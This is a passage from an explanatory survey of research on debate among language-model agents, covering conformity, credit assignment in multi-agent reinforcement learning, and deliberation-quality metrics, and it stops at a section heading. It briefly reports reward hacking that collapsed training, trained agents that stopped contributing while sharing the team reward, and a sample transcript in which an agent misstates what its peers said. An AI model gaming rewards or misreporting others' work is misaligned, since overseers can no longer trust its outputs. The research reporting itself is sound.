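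The puzzle results are compatible with the proof in *Debate or Vote* because the proof assumes identical agents that ignore one another's reasons, while the agents in the puzzle experiments were unequal and could check the reasons they were given. The experiments mostly used small 2025 models, and stronger models may gain less from debate if they already solve the puzzles alone.

### Right answers lost in debate

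Debate often lowers accuracy on questions where arguments are harder to check. Wynn and colleagues built ten teams from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on common-sense questions, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, and grade-school mathematics. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The vote after debate was less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on MMLU, in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents.

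Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. With three copies of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy changed by less than a point on every task, much as the counting model predicts. The seven largest falls all came in teams that included Mistral, the weakest of the three models. But teams of mixed ability didn't always get worse. One GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on mathematics. These are all small models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current models.

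Overall, agents changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Some agents that kept a right answer in the first round of debate gave it up in the next. This looks like social pressure, but question difficulty could also explain it. An agent is more likely to be alone with the right answer when the question is hard, and it may also be less sure of itself on a hard question.

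Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the agents prioritise accuracy by telling each one that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. This did not help the agents recognise which argument was right. They gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The payoff was only described in the prompt and never given, so the result may not hold for agents trained to maximise accuracy.

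### Persuasion, conformity and random change

Hao and colleagues used five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to measure how often agents change an answer merely because they are asked again. They started with 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and studied 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. This gave 5,200 first answers, one from each agent per question.

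Each agent then answered again from the same first answer under three conditions: with no information about its peers, with the peers' answers only, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. Agents changed 36.98% of their answers when they had no information about their peers.

The agents kept the other 3,277 answers when they reconsidered alone. In 29.30% of these cases, they switched to a peer's answer when they saw the peers' answers without reasoning, which is conformity in the strict sense. In another 487 cases, they switched only when they saw the reasoning as well. These cases are the closest the experiment comes to persuasion, although a longer prompt or chance may account for some of them.

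| When the agent changed its answer | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after it saw peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after it read peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Conformity did slightly more good than harm, and apparent persuasion had no net benefit. The labels are therefore weak indicators of quality, because an agent can correct an error by copying or adopt one after hearing a convincing argument. The chance of a correction also depended on whether any peer had the right answer. When an agent kept a wrong answer, no other agent had the right one in 49.2% of cases.

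After Hao and colleagues also adjusted for the number of peers that supported the agent's own answer, agents that saw only answers switched from a wrong answer to a right one 33% of the time when a right answer was available, and from a right answer to a wrong one 24% of the time. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, these rates rose to 40% and 32%. Agents were therefore more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, but reading the arguments mainly made them change answers more often and did not make them better at telling good changes from bad ones.

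In a separate experiment, agents adopted a peer's wrong answer more often when a bad argument came with it. The researchers had selected questions on which agents seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave only the answer, in 78.2% when the peer added text that looked like reasoning but didn't address the problem, and in 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. Two newer models were harder to mislead, but a false argument still raised the rate compared with the answer alone, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus.

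Reading one another's reasoning did not make the group more accurate overall than reconsidering alone. A vote on the agents' first answers was right on 76.22% of the 4,900 questions. The vote was right on 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and on the same percentage after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the group's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

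For the answers most likely to change, a prompt that encouraged independence from peers reduced both harmful and helpful changes, with no detectable effect on accuracy. A rule that penalises conformity will also discourage helpful changes unless something else can identify the right answer.

The rates also differ greatly between models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Designers would need to measure this rate for their own models before interpreting a changed answer.

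### When agents disagree but don't change their minds

Qian studied newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues in groups of two or three. The questions have no right answers, so the study could measure whether agents changed their views but not whether they improved them. In each reply, an agent reported how far it agreed with its peer's message and which answer it now favoured.

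The tone of the instructions greatly affected what the agents said. When told to look for common ground, they reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies, depending on the team. When told to test each position hard, they reported it in 10 to 19%. They rarely changed their answers in either case. Agents changed their chosen option in 4 to 5% of the turns sampled from two-agent debates, and across all the teams they ended with the option they had started with in 92 to 97% of cases.

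The agents mostly agreed to begin with, which partly explains this stability. To test the effect of real opposition, Qian secretly told one agent in a pair to argue against the other's main point. The other agent then disagreed much more often, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Frequent objections in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that an agent changed its option.

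Agents can also take in an argument without changing their answer. In one debate, Inkling and a GPT-5.6 agent both completely rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. The GPT agent challenged two of Inkling's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. Counting only changed answers would miss this engagement.

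Another test suggests that some agents respond to the argument and not just to extra text. Qian asked the two models with public weights to rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7, after either a peer's message or meaningless filler of about the same length. In exchanges where both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after a real argument. Inkling's average barely differed, at 6.97 after filler and 6.84 after an argument.

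### The same answer for different reasons

Agents that agree on an answer may have incompatible reasons for it. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. The first explains that atropine stimulates a receptor that speeds up the heart, the second that it blocks a receptor that slows the heart down, and the third that it stops an enzyme from breaking down a chemical messenger. Only the second explanation is right, but a vote counts all three agents as correct.

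To measure this, Wang and Yang split each explanation into steps and compare the agents that gave the majority answer. For a step $r$ by one agent and a step $s$ by another,

$$\text{align}(r,s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a classifier finds a contradiction,} \\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_r, \mathbf{e}_s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_r$ and $\mathbf{e}_s$ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each step, and the cosine is higher when the meanings are closer. For each step, a program finds the best match in the other agent's explanation. It then averages the results over all steps and pairs of agents, and rescales the average to give an alignment score between 0 and 1. The researchers also report similarity without the contradiction rule, and a contradiction rate, which is the share of steps whose best match still contradicts them.

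In one experiment, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered about 500 questions from each of two medical benchmarks, before and after one round of debate.

| Measure | MedQA before | MedQA after | MedThink-Bench before | MedThink-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate | 0.104 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.054 |
| Similarity | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Open contradictions became rarer, but the explanations became less alike. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. The debaters' alignment scores were also lower than those of agents that had answered without debate, by 0.08 standard deviations on MedQA, which could be chance, and by 0.30 on MedThink-Bench. The gap was 1.32 with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions. The debaters' explanations also covered a smaller share of the points that medical experts had listed as important, by 8.6 percentage points.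 Debate had almost no effect on accuracy, which rose by 0.4 points on MedQA and stayed the same on MedThink-Bench.

The fall in contradictions looks less certain than the fall in similarity. After debate, about 15% of questions had no majority answer, so the measures exclude them. In the extreme case where every step on those questions contradicted its best match, debate would have a higher contradiction rate than independent answers. Excluding those questions probably made the fall in similarity look smaller, because the remaining questions were probably easier, and agents usually explain easy questions in more similar ways.

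Less similar explanations aren't always worse, since two sound arguments can support the same answer with different reasoning. Among the 50 least aligned MedQA cases with a right answer, 23 involved different explanations that didn't conflict, and only two involved contradictory facts. In another 11, an agent adopted the majority answer without giving any reasoning. The alignment score doesn't distinguish these cases, although copying an answer without reasons is a much clearer failure than reaching it through different reasoning. The scores also correlated only weakly (0.26) with ratings from three medically trained readers.

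Wang and Yang then required agents to support each claim with a named medical fact and to say whether they agreed with specific claims by their peers. Alignment rose by 1.43 to 1.99 standard deviations compared with ordinary debate. Some of this increase may reflect the shared format, but removing the format's labels reduced the effect by only 6 to 10%. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen and 6.0 points lower with Llama, though neither difference is statistically significant. Optimising only for the accuracy of final answers would not have favoured the new format.

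## How training on final answers affects cooperation between agents

Most of the debaters in the previous section had not been trained for debate. Reinforcement learning can train agents to debate, because it changes how they behave instead of selecting among pipelines. The reward usually still depends only on the final answer, and the whole team has to share it.

### One reward for a whole conversation

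A popular training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same question. A program gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ and calculates its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while two are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73.

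When an attempt is a conversation between agents, the simplest approach gives every turn the same advantage. If one agent solves the problem and the other sends a blank reply, the blank reply gets the same advantage as the solution when the team's answer is right. If an agent spots a real mistake but the team still ends on a wrong answer, training discourages the correction along with the other turns.

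Credit assignment is the problem of dividing a shared reward among the turns and agents that earned it. Training over many conversations partly solves this problem. If blank replies lead to more wrong answers, they appear more often in conversations with a negative advantage, and training gradually makes them rarer. But this works slowly when a single turn has little effect on the result, and it doesn't work at all if one agent can solve the tasks alone, because the other agent's blank replies then don't lower the team's reward.

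"Lazy agents" were a familiar problem in older reinforcement learning research, mostly in teams whose members act at the same time. One remedy compares the team's reward with an estimate of what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. For example, if a team answers 78% of questions correctly, and would answer 77% correctly with blank replies from one agent, that agent gets credit for one percentage point. With language models, this comparison takes a lot of compute because the rest of each conversation has to be generated again.

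### An agent that stopped contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system Wan and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. In ReMA, a planning agent breaks a problem into steps and monitors progress, while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two agents alternate until the planning agent declares the problem finished. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn shares the reward for the final answer.

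Zhang and colleagues measured a turn's influence by stopping the model from attending to that turn's text and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. They expressed the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, so a value near zero means the turn contributed almost nothing to the next one.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training of a seven-billion-parameter model, the planning agent's influence grew, while the reasoning agent's rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The reasoning agent had begun to send blank replies, or to summarise and copy what the planning agent had written.

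In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planning agent noticed the two Ls but missed the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply, the planning agent declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent repeated 2,520. A team that Zhang and colleagues trained with their own method found the right answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, after its planning agent asked which letters repeat and its reasoning agent identified both pairs.

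On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the team scored 75.0% before ReMA training and 74.4% after it. Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompts, telling the reasoning agent never to send trivial replies and the planning agent to leave the final calculation to its partner. This raised the score to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence, although the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. Their full method reached 78.4%.

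The first three scores differ by at most six problems, which is well within the margin of error, so they don't show that ReMA training reduced accuracy. Averages over seven mathematics benchmarks suggest that it helped:

| Model size | Untrained team | Team after ReMA training | Single agent trained on final answers | Team after Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 42.6% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
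| 7 billion | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

The single agent, also trained with a reward for final answers, beat the ReMA team at every size. Training improved the team's answers while one of its two agents gradually stopped contributing, and having a second agent gave no advantage over working alone.

### How the loss formula weights short conversations

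Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss formula, the expression that turns rewards into changes in the model. ReMA's formula divides the contribution of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation, to avoid a bias towards long conversations. If $Z_t$ is the push that turn $t$ would otherwise exert on the model, its actual push in a conversation of $T$ turns is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{T}\,Z_t.$$

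Suppose two conversations start identically and then diverge, with one ending after two turns and the other after four. Both give the right answer and have an advantage of 0.58. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one, so where they diverge, training reinforces the choice that led to the short conversation by 0.29 and the choice that led to the long one by about 0.14. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the short conversation has the stronger effect unless $Z_t$ is larger in the long one by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths, which here is two.

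The theorem matters for cooperation because lazy conversations, those with blank or copied replies, tend to be short. Over the first 20 training steps, they consistently had fewer turns than the others.

For wrong answers, the formula has the opposite effect. With an advantage of −1.73, the short conversation gets −0.87 per turn and the long one −0.43, so training discourages the short one more. Zhang and colleagues write that training discourages the short one less, which contradicts their formula.

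The two effects can cancel. If short and long conversations are each right 75% of the time, the average advantage of both kinds is 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1.73, which is zero, and it stays zero whether it is divided by two or by four. The weighting mainly makes training react more strongly to short conversations, promoting them faster if they are right more often than average and suppressing them faster if they are right less often. The theorem can therefore explain a drift towards lazy conversations only if those conversations were right more often than average early in training, which it does not establish.

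A designer can remove the division by $T$ without changing the reward for final answers. To the extent that the weighting caused the laziness, the problem is the loss formula rather than the choice of accuracy as the target.

### Credit for influence and for starting again

Zhang and colleagues first removed the division. They say this reduced laziness but did not eliminate it, so they added two further rewards.

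The first rewards a turn for influencing the next one. For each turn, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to the next turn, both with the earlier turn in view and with it removed. An estimate from a single conversation is noisy and depends on the exact wording, so the program averages over turns with nearly the same meaning from other attempts, which avoids generating new conversations. The printed formula subtracts the two values in an order that would reward turns for having little effect. This is presumably a mistake, since the method is meant to do the opposite and influence rose for both agents during training.

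The other reward concerns restarts. The reasoning agent can write a special marker to discard its earlier replies and begin again from the planning agent's instructions. The program checks whether hiding those earlier replies makes the team's final answer more or less probable. If the final answer is right, the restart earns +1 when hiding them makes it more probable and −1 when hiding them makes it less probable. If the final answer is wrong, the signs are reversed.

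The advantage of each turn is then

$$A^{\text{step}} = \tilde{A} + 0.1\,\tilde{C} + 0.1\,\tilde{R},$$

where $\tilde{A}$ comes from the final answer, $\tilde{C}$ from influence and $\tilde{R}$ from restarts, all on comparable scales. The final answer still has by far the largest weight. It has to, because influence doesn't measure quality. The planning agent's faulty formula for ELLIPSE was highly influential, since it determined the team's answer.

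Zhang and colleagues tested the three changes by leaving out one at a time. The last column is the average of the four benchmarks:

| Version (7 billion parameters) | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| With the division by $T$ kept | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% | 45.0% |
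| Without credit for influence | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% | 43.6% |
| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% | 41.0% |
| Single agent | 16.7% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 48.6% | 46.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 only 40, so their scores are imprecise, but leaving out any of the changes lowered the score on all four benchmarks. Removing credit for influence or keeping the division by $T$ brought the team's average below the single agent's.

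No version in the table removes only the division, so the table can't show how well a team would do with a corrected loss formula and a reward for final answers alone. The closest is the version without credit for influence, which beat ReMA by 2.7 points on average but still had the restart reward.

Some of the full method's gain over ReMA may also come from an advantage in its training data. The base model rarely restarted by itself, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on example conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. Their illustration of a restart is also unconvincing, because they present it as recovery from a mistake when the earlier reply contains none. The reasoning agent correctly finds the four points where two parabolas cross a circle, restarts, and lists the same four points.

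They also tried a more obvious remedy, in which a separate model scored the reasoning in each turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. Another possible cause is that their formula adds the scores to the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities, which the training method uses to keep each update small, rather than to the advantage. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against scoring individual turns.

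### Debaters that gave only answers

Zhu and colleagues found a different problem when they trained the confidence-sharing debaters from the previous section. During training, the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and confidence and wrote only a final answer.

The reward behind this behaviour appears to have been slightly broader than accuracy. It combined correctness with a score for stated confidence. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, the confidence score is proportional to

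$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w).$$

An agent that states 90% confidence scores −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. At 50% confidence it scores −0.69 either way. High confidence therefore improves an agent's average score only when the agent is usually right. Neither part of the reward requires the agent to respond to its peers or give reasons for its answer.

Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases typical of discussion, including "I agree", "but I think", "convinced" and "skeptical". In the final reward, these phrases had a weight of 5, compared with 10 for a correct answer and 3 for confidence.

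One of their sample transcripts shows that the phrases don't guarantee sound reasoning. The question is which phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon, and the right answer is third quarter. An agent that had answered "full" reviews its four peers by number, praises Agent 3's reasoning and switches to third quarter. It also says that it and Agent 3 had both started with "full", although Agent 3 had answered third quarter. It then says Agent 4 correctly pointed out that the Moon must be fully illuminated when it sets at noon, which is false. The agent raises its confidence from 3 to 8 out of 10.

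Zhu and colleagues did not test the phrase reward on its own. They give no figures for how often agents stopped engaging, either before or after they introduced it. They did compare training with and without the confidence reward, but they don't specify whether the version without it kept the phrase reward. The averages below cover six benchmarks in mathematics, common sense, science and general knowledge:

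| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, after training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| The same, after training with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% |

With the confidence reward, the trained debaters beat the vote by 1.7 points with Qwen and 2.4 with Llama. Without it, the trained Qwen debaters scored slightly below both the vote and untrained debaters that started from the same kind of varied answers. Adding the reward raised the score by about two points with Qwen and one with Llama, and improved it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Without varied first answers, training with the confidence reward beat training without it in only 9 of the 12 combinations, although Zhu and colleagues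 write that it does so on every dataset.

The comparison with voting somewhat favours the debaters, because the vote used five answers from an untrained model. The debaters had trained on questions from four of the six benchmarks, and their five starting answers came from a pool of ten. A vote among the trained model's first answers would be a fairer test of what the discussion adds.

### Correctness rewards that made debate more useful

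Other researchers have trained debaters almost entirely on correctness and found that the debaters make better use of their peers' answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one model by repeating two stages.

1. The model solves a problem eight times, and each solution earns +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program keeps only problems with both right and wrong solutions.
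2. The program picks two of the solutions and presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as a peer's. The prompt asks the model to find where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps, and either defend its answer or admit that it was wrong.
3. The model writes several replies to this prompt. Each reply again earns +1 or −1 for its final answer alone.
4. Training uses the rewards from both stages.

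The model is prompted to give criticism, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it gives any. In the more successful version of the method, one solution gives the most common answer and the other gives the second most common, and the two are shown in random order. The model therefore can't rely on counting answers or always choosing the first solution.

Liu and colleagues compared this model with one that had trained only to solve problems alone, with the same kind of reward. They then ran debates among five copies of each model. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

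| Model | Training | Vote on first answers | Vote after one round of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alone | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Alone | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | With debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Alone | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | With debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate barely helped the models that had trained alone. The largest model trained with debate scored 4.9 points higher after debate than in a vote on its first answers. Extra computation during training doesn't seem to explain this difference. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% after debate, even though its shorter course of debate training used less computation than training a model alone.

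Debate training also improved how agents revised their answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of answers that changed from wrong to right from 5.3% to 9.4%, and lowered the share that changed from right to wrong from 3.3% to 2.2%. These debates used a plain prompt that only asked agents to use the others' opinions as advice, so the benefit did not depend on the detailed instructions used in training.

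Liu and colleagues explain the benefit by extending the counting model from the previous section. After reading its peers' answers, an agent also adds counts based on its criticism of them. Suppose an agent has five counts and a belief of 0.6 in the right answer, reads five answers, and adds two counts from criticism. If its criticism were worthless, 1.2 of the two counts would fall on the right answer on average. If 1.6 do, its expected belief rises by 0.4/(5 + 5 + 2), or about 0.03. The total number of counts grows every round, so equally good criticism changes the belief less each time. This is one reason to expect most of the gain from debate in the first few rounds. Another is that the agents' answers become more alike, which makes the vote less useful.

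Direct evidence about the quality of the criticism is weaker. An LLM judge rated critiques by the 4-billion-parameter model from 0 to 9, and the average rose from 3.17 to 3.74 with debate training. For this evaluation, the model had to identify a conflict, give a step-by-step critique and decide whether to keep or revise the answer. The training prompt had required almost the same thing, so the trained model had practised the format. The correctness of the critiques rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3, and on AIME 2024 it hardly changed.

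The trained agents could still mislead one another. On MATH500, debate slightly lowered the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model even after debate training. In one case, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), and most gave the right answer, 2k + 2. One agent went on to give the coefficient of k, which the problem had not asked for, and answered 2. Over the next two rounds, more agents began answering this invented question. Liu and colleagues suspect that long, wrong responses made up most of the text the agents read. In this case study, first responses with wrong answers averaged about 7,100 tokens, compared with 2,200 for right ones.

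The benefit was also smaller outside mathematics. On four tests of common sense, medical knowledge and human preferences, debate after the more successful form of training improved on the vote by only 0.2 points on average. That was still better than debate among models trained alone, which scored 1.2 points below the vote.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, divide the work between three generators, which answer first, and three critics, which read those answers and give their own. All six are versions of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both roles earn rewards for correct and concise answers, and correctness counts for more. Instead of GRPO's usual comparison, the method measures a critic's answer against the average accuracy of the generators on that question:

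$$A_{\text{critic}} = 2\,(\text{correct} - \text{accuracy of generators}) + \text{length bonus}.$$

Excluding the length bonus, a critic gets +2 if it is right when all the generators are wrong, 0 if it is right when they are all right, and −2 if it is wrong when they are all right.

For any given question, the formula subtracts the same amount from the reward for every answer the critic could give. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows that subtracting such a constant does not change, on average, which answers training favours, although it can make training more or less noisy. The critics' goal is therefore still to be correct and brief, and the formula gives them less of a special incentive to correct the generators than it appears to.

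Across five mathematics benchmarks, the trained team averaged 41.9% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for the base model in the same arrangement. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for untrained critics. Training critics with the usual GRPO advantage instead gave 41.1% accuracy. The 0.8-point difference is not statistically significant, as expected from the argument about constants.

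It isn't clear that the critics learned a skill specific to debate. Their answers were 5.2 points more accurate than the generators', compared with a gap of 3.8 points for the base model. But two models that had trained only to solve problems alone, DeepScaleR and a retrained version of STILL-3, gained 5.0 points from the same procedure. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their team with a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

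### Why the results differ

These experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Zhang's group measured how much a turn affects the next one, Zhu's group observed what the agents wrote, and Liu's and Pulici's groups mainly counted corrected answers. For example, a debater that writes only an answer could still have become better at choosing among its peers' answers.

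How each method assigns credit probably explains part of the rest. In ReMA, an agent's reward depends on a long conversation in which its partner can do all the work. In self-debate training, the model writes several replies to the same two solutions, and each reply succeeds or fails by itself. A reply that ignores a useful argument competes directly with one that uses it, and no partner can compensate for the omission.

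Separate rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues also rewarded each reply separately, and their agents still stopped engaging. But their debaters could see the whole group's answers and worked mostly on multiple-choice questions. Choosing the most popular or most confident answer works well in that setting and requires no discussion. Liu and colleagues' model was given two solutions to a hard mathematics problem, each supporting a different answer, so it had to check the working to do much better than guessing. This comparison suggests that rewarding correct answers encourages agents to engage when that is the easiest way to be right.

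No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly. Researchers could train copies of the same model on the same questions, varying separately whether each turn has its own reward and whether the agents can find a good answer by counting votes. They could then replace a peer's sound argument with a flawed one for the same answer. This change would make agents adopt the answer less often if they had learned to use reasons, but not if they had learned to count votes.

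## How reasoning quality and engagement are measured

Rerunning debates with altered arguments takes a lot of computation, so most researchers score existing transcripts instead. Many have borrowed their scoring criteria from political theory, where there are no known correct answers to check against.

### Criteria from theories of deliberation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished strategic action, in which speakers try to influence others to get what they want, from communicative action, in which they try to reach an understanding. In communicative action, each speaker implicitly guarantees that they could give good reasons for what they say, and listeners are free to accept or reject the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators think he failed to prove that strategic action depends on communicative action, though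 some still find the distinction useful.

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson made the related demand that citizens who disagree give one another reasons the other side could accept. On either view, a group that agrees because its members gave in to pressure has not deliberated well.

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, turned Habermas's ideal into a coding scheme called the Discourse Quality Index. A trained reader takes each speech that proposes a decision and rates it in seven categories. They cover whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully the speaker justified the proposal, whether the speaker appealed to the common good, three kinds of respect, and attempts at compromise. Justification has four levels, which an invented speech about traffic can illustrate:

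| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reason | "We should close the centre to cars." |
| 1 | A reason with no link to the proposal | "We should close the centre to cars. Asthma is rising." |
| 2 | One complete argument | "Exhaust fumes make asthma worse, so closing the centre to cars would prevent attacks." |
| 3 | At least two complete arguments | The same, plus an argument about road deaths |

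The scale measures whether arguments are complete, so two complete arguments from false premises still earn a 3. Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity, which Habermas required, because a reader can't observe what a speaker really wants. None of the seven categories records whether anyone changed their mind.

### Four scores for the course of a debate

To measure this, *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a discussion can go wrong and gives a formula to detect each one. The list draws on the same theorists and on work about domination and groupthink.

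The formulas use two numbers for each agent in each round. The first, $x_a^t$, is the agent's stance on a statement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The second, $q_a^t$, is a quality score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent justifies its position given the discussion so far. An LLM judge assigns this score after reading the question, the earlier turns and the agent's message.

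The **engagement score** is the average change of stance per agent and round, weighted by quality. With $A$ agents and $T$ rounds,

$$\text{engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\lvert x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\rvert.$$

It is low if agents never move, or if they move without good reasons.

**Responsiveness** concerns the direction of the change. An agent's update counts as responsive if it brings the agent closer to the average stance of the others in the previous round, $\mu_{-a}^{t-1}$:

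$$\lvert x_a^t - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}\rvert < \lvert x_a^{t-1} - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}\rvert.$$

Pitre and colleagues describe the score as the percentage of updates that pass this test, and they again give more weight to well-argued updates.

**Influence asymmetry** measures domination. Agent $a$ earns influence whenever another agent $b$ moves closer to the stance $a$ held in the previous round:

$$I_a = \sum_{b \neq a}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_b^t\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,\lvert x_b^t - x_a^{t-1}\rvert < \lvert x_b^{t-1} - x_a^{t-1}\rvert\,\big].$$

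Dividing each agent's influence by the total gives its share, $p_a$, and the asymmetry is

$$\text{asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The fraction is 1 when all agents have equal influence and 0 when one agent has all of it, so an asymmetry of 1 means complete domination.

**Balance** is meant to catch groups that agree too fast or swing back and forth. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of the stances in round $t$, which is large when agents disagree widely. $C_{\text{total}}$ is the fall in $\sigma$ over the whole debate, $C_{\max}$ is the largest fall in a single round, and $V$ is the number of times disagreement switches between shrinking and growing. Then

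$$\text{balance} = \Big(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}} + \varepsilon}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A group that does all its converging in one round gets a balance of 0.

### A lively debate with one winner

Suppose three agents discuss whether a city should close its centre to cars, and the judge gives every message a quality of 0.8.

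| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent C | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

B moves two points in total and C moves three, so the engagement score is 0.8 × 5 / (3 × 2), or 0.67. All four changes are responsive. In round 1, for instance, A and B average 0.5, so C's move from −2 to 0 cuts its distance to that average from 2.5 to 0.5.

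Each of the four moves also brings an agent closer to A, so A's influence is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. B and C have no influence. When C moves from −2 to 0, it ends up just as far from B's old position, on the other side. In the last round, B and C both move away from 0, where they both started, so neither gets closer to the other's old position. A's share of the influence and the asymmetry are therefore both 1.

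The standard deviation falls by 0.76 and then by 0.47, a total of 1.23. Disagreement never grows, so $V$ is 0 and the balance is 1 − 0.76/1.23, or about 0.38.

These scores are good compared with those from real debates. In the political debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, the engagement score averaged between 0.21 and 0.27, depending on the number of agents and whether they were copies of one model, and balance averaged between 0.12 and 0.20. The invented debate is much livelier and more gradual, but A decided the whole outcome without changing its position, which a single combined score could easily obscure.

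The example also shows how the engagement score differs from engagement in the ordinary sense. A adds nothing to the score, and would still add nothing if it had answered every objection carefully and kept its view for good reasons.

### How the scores did in tests

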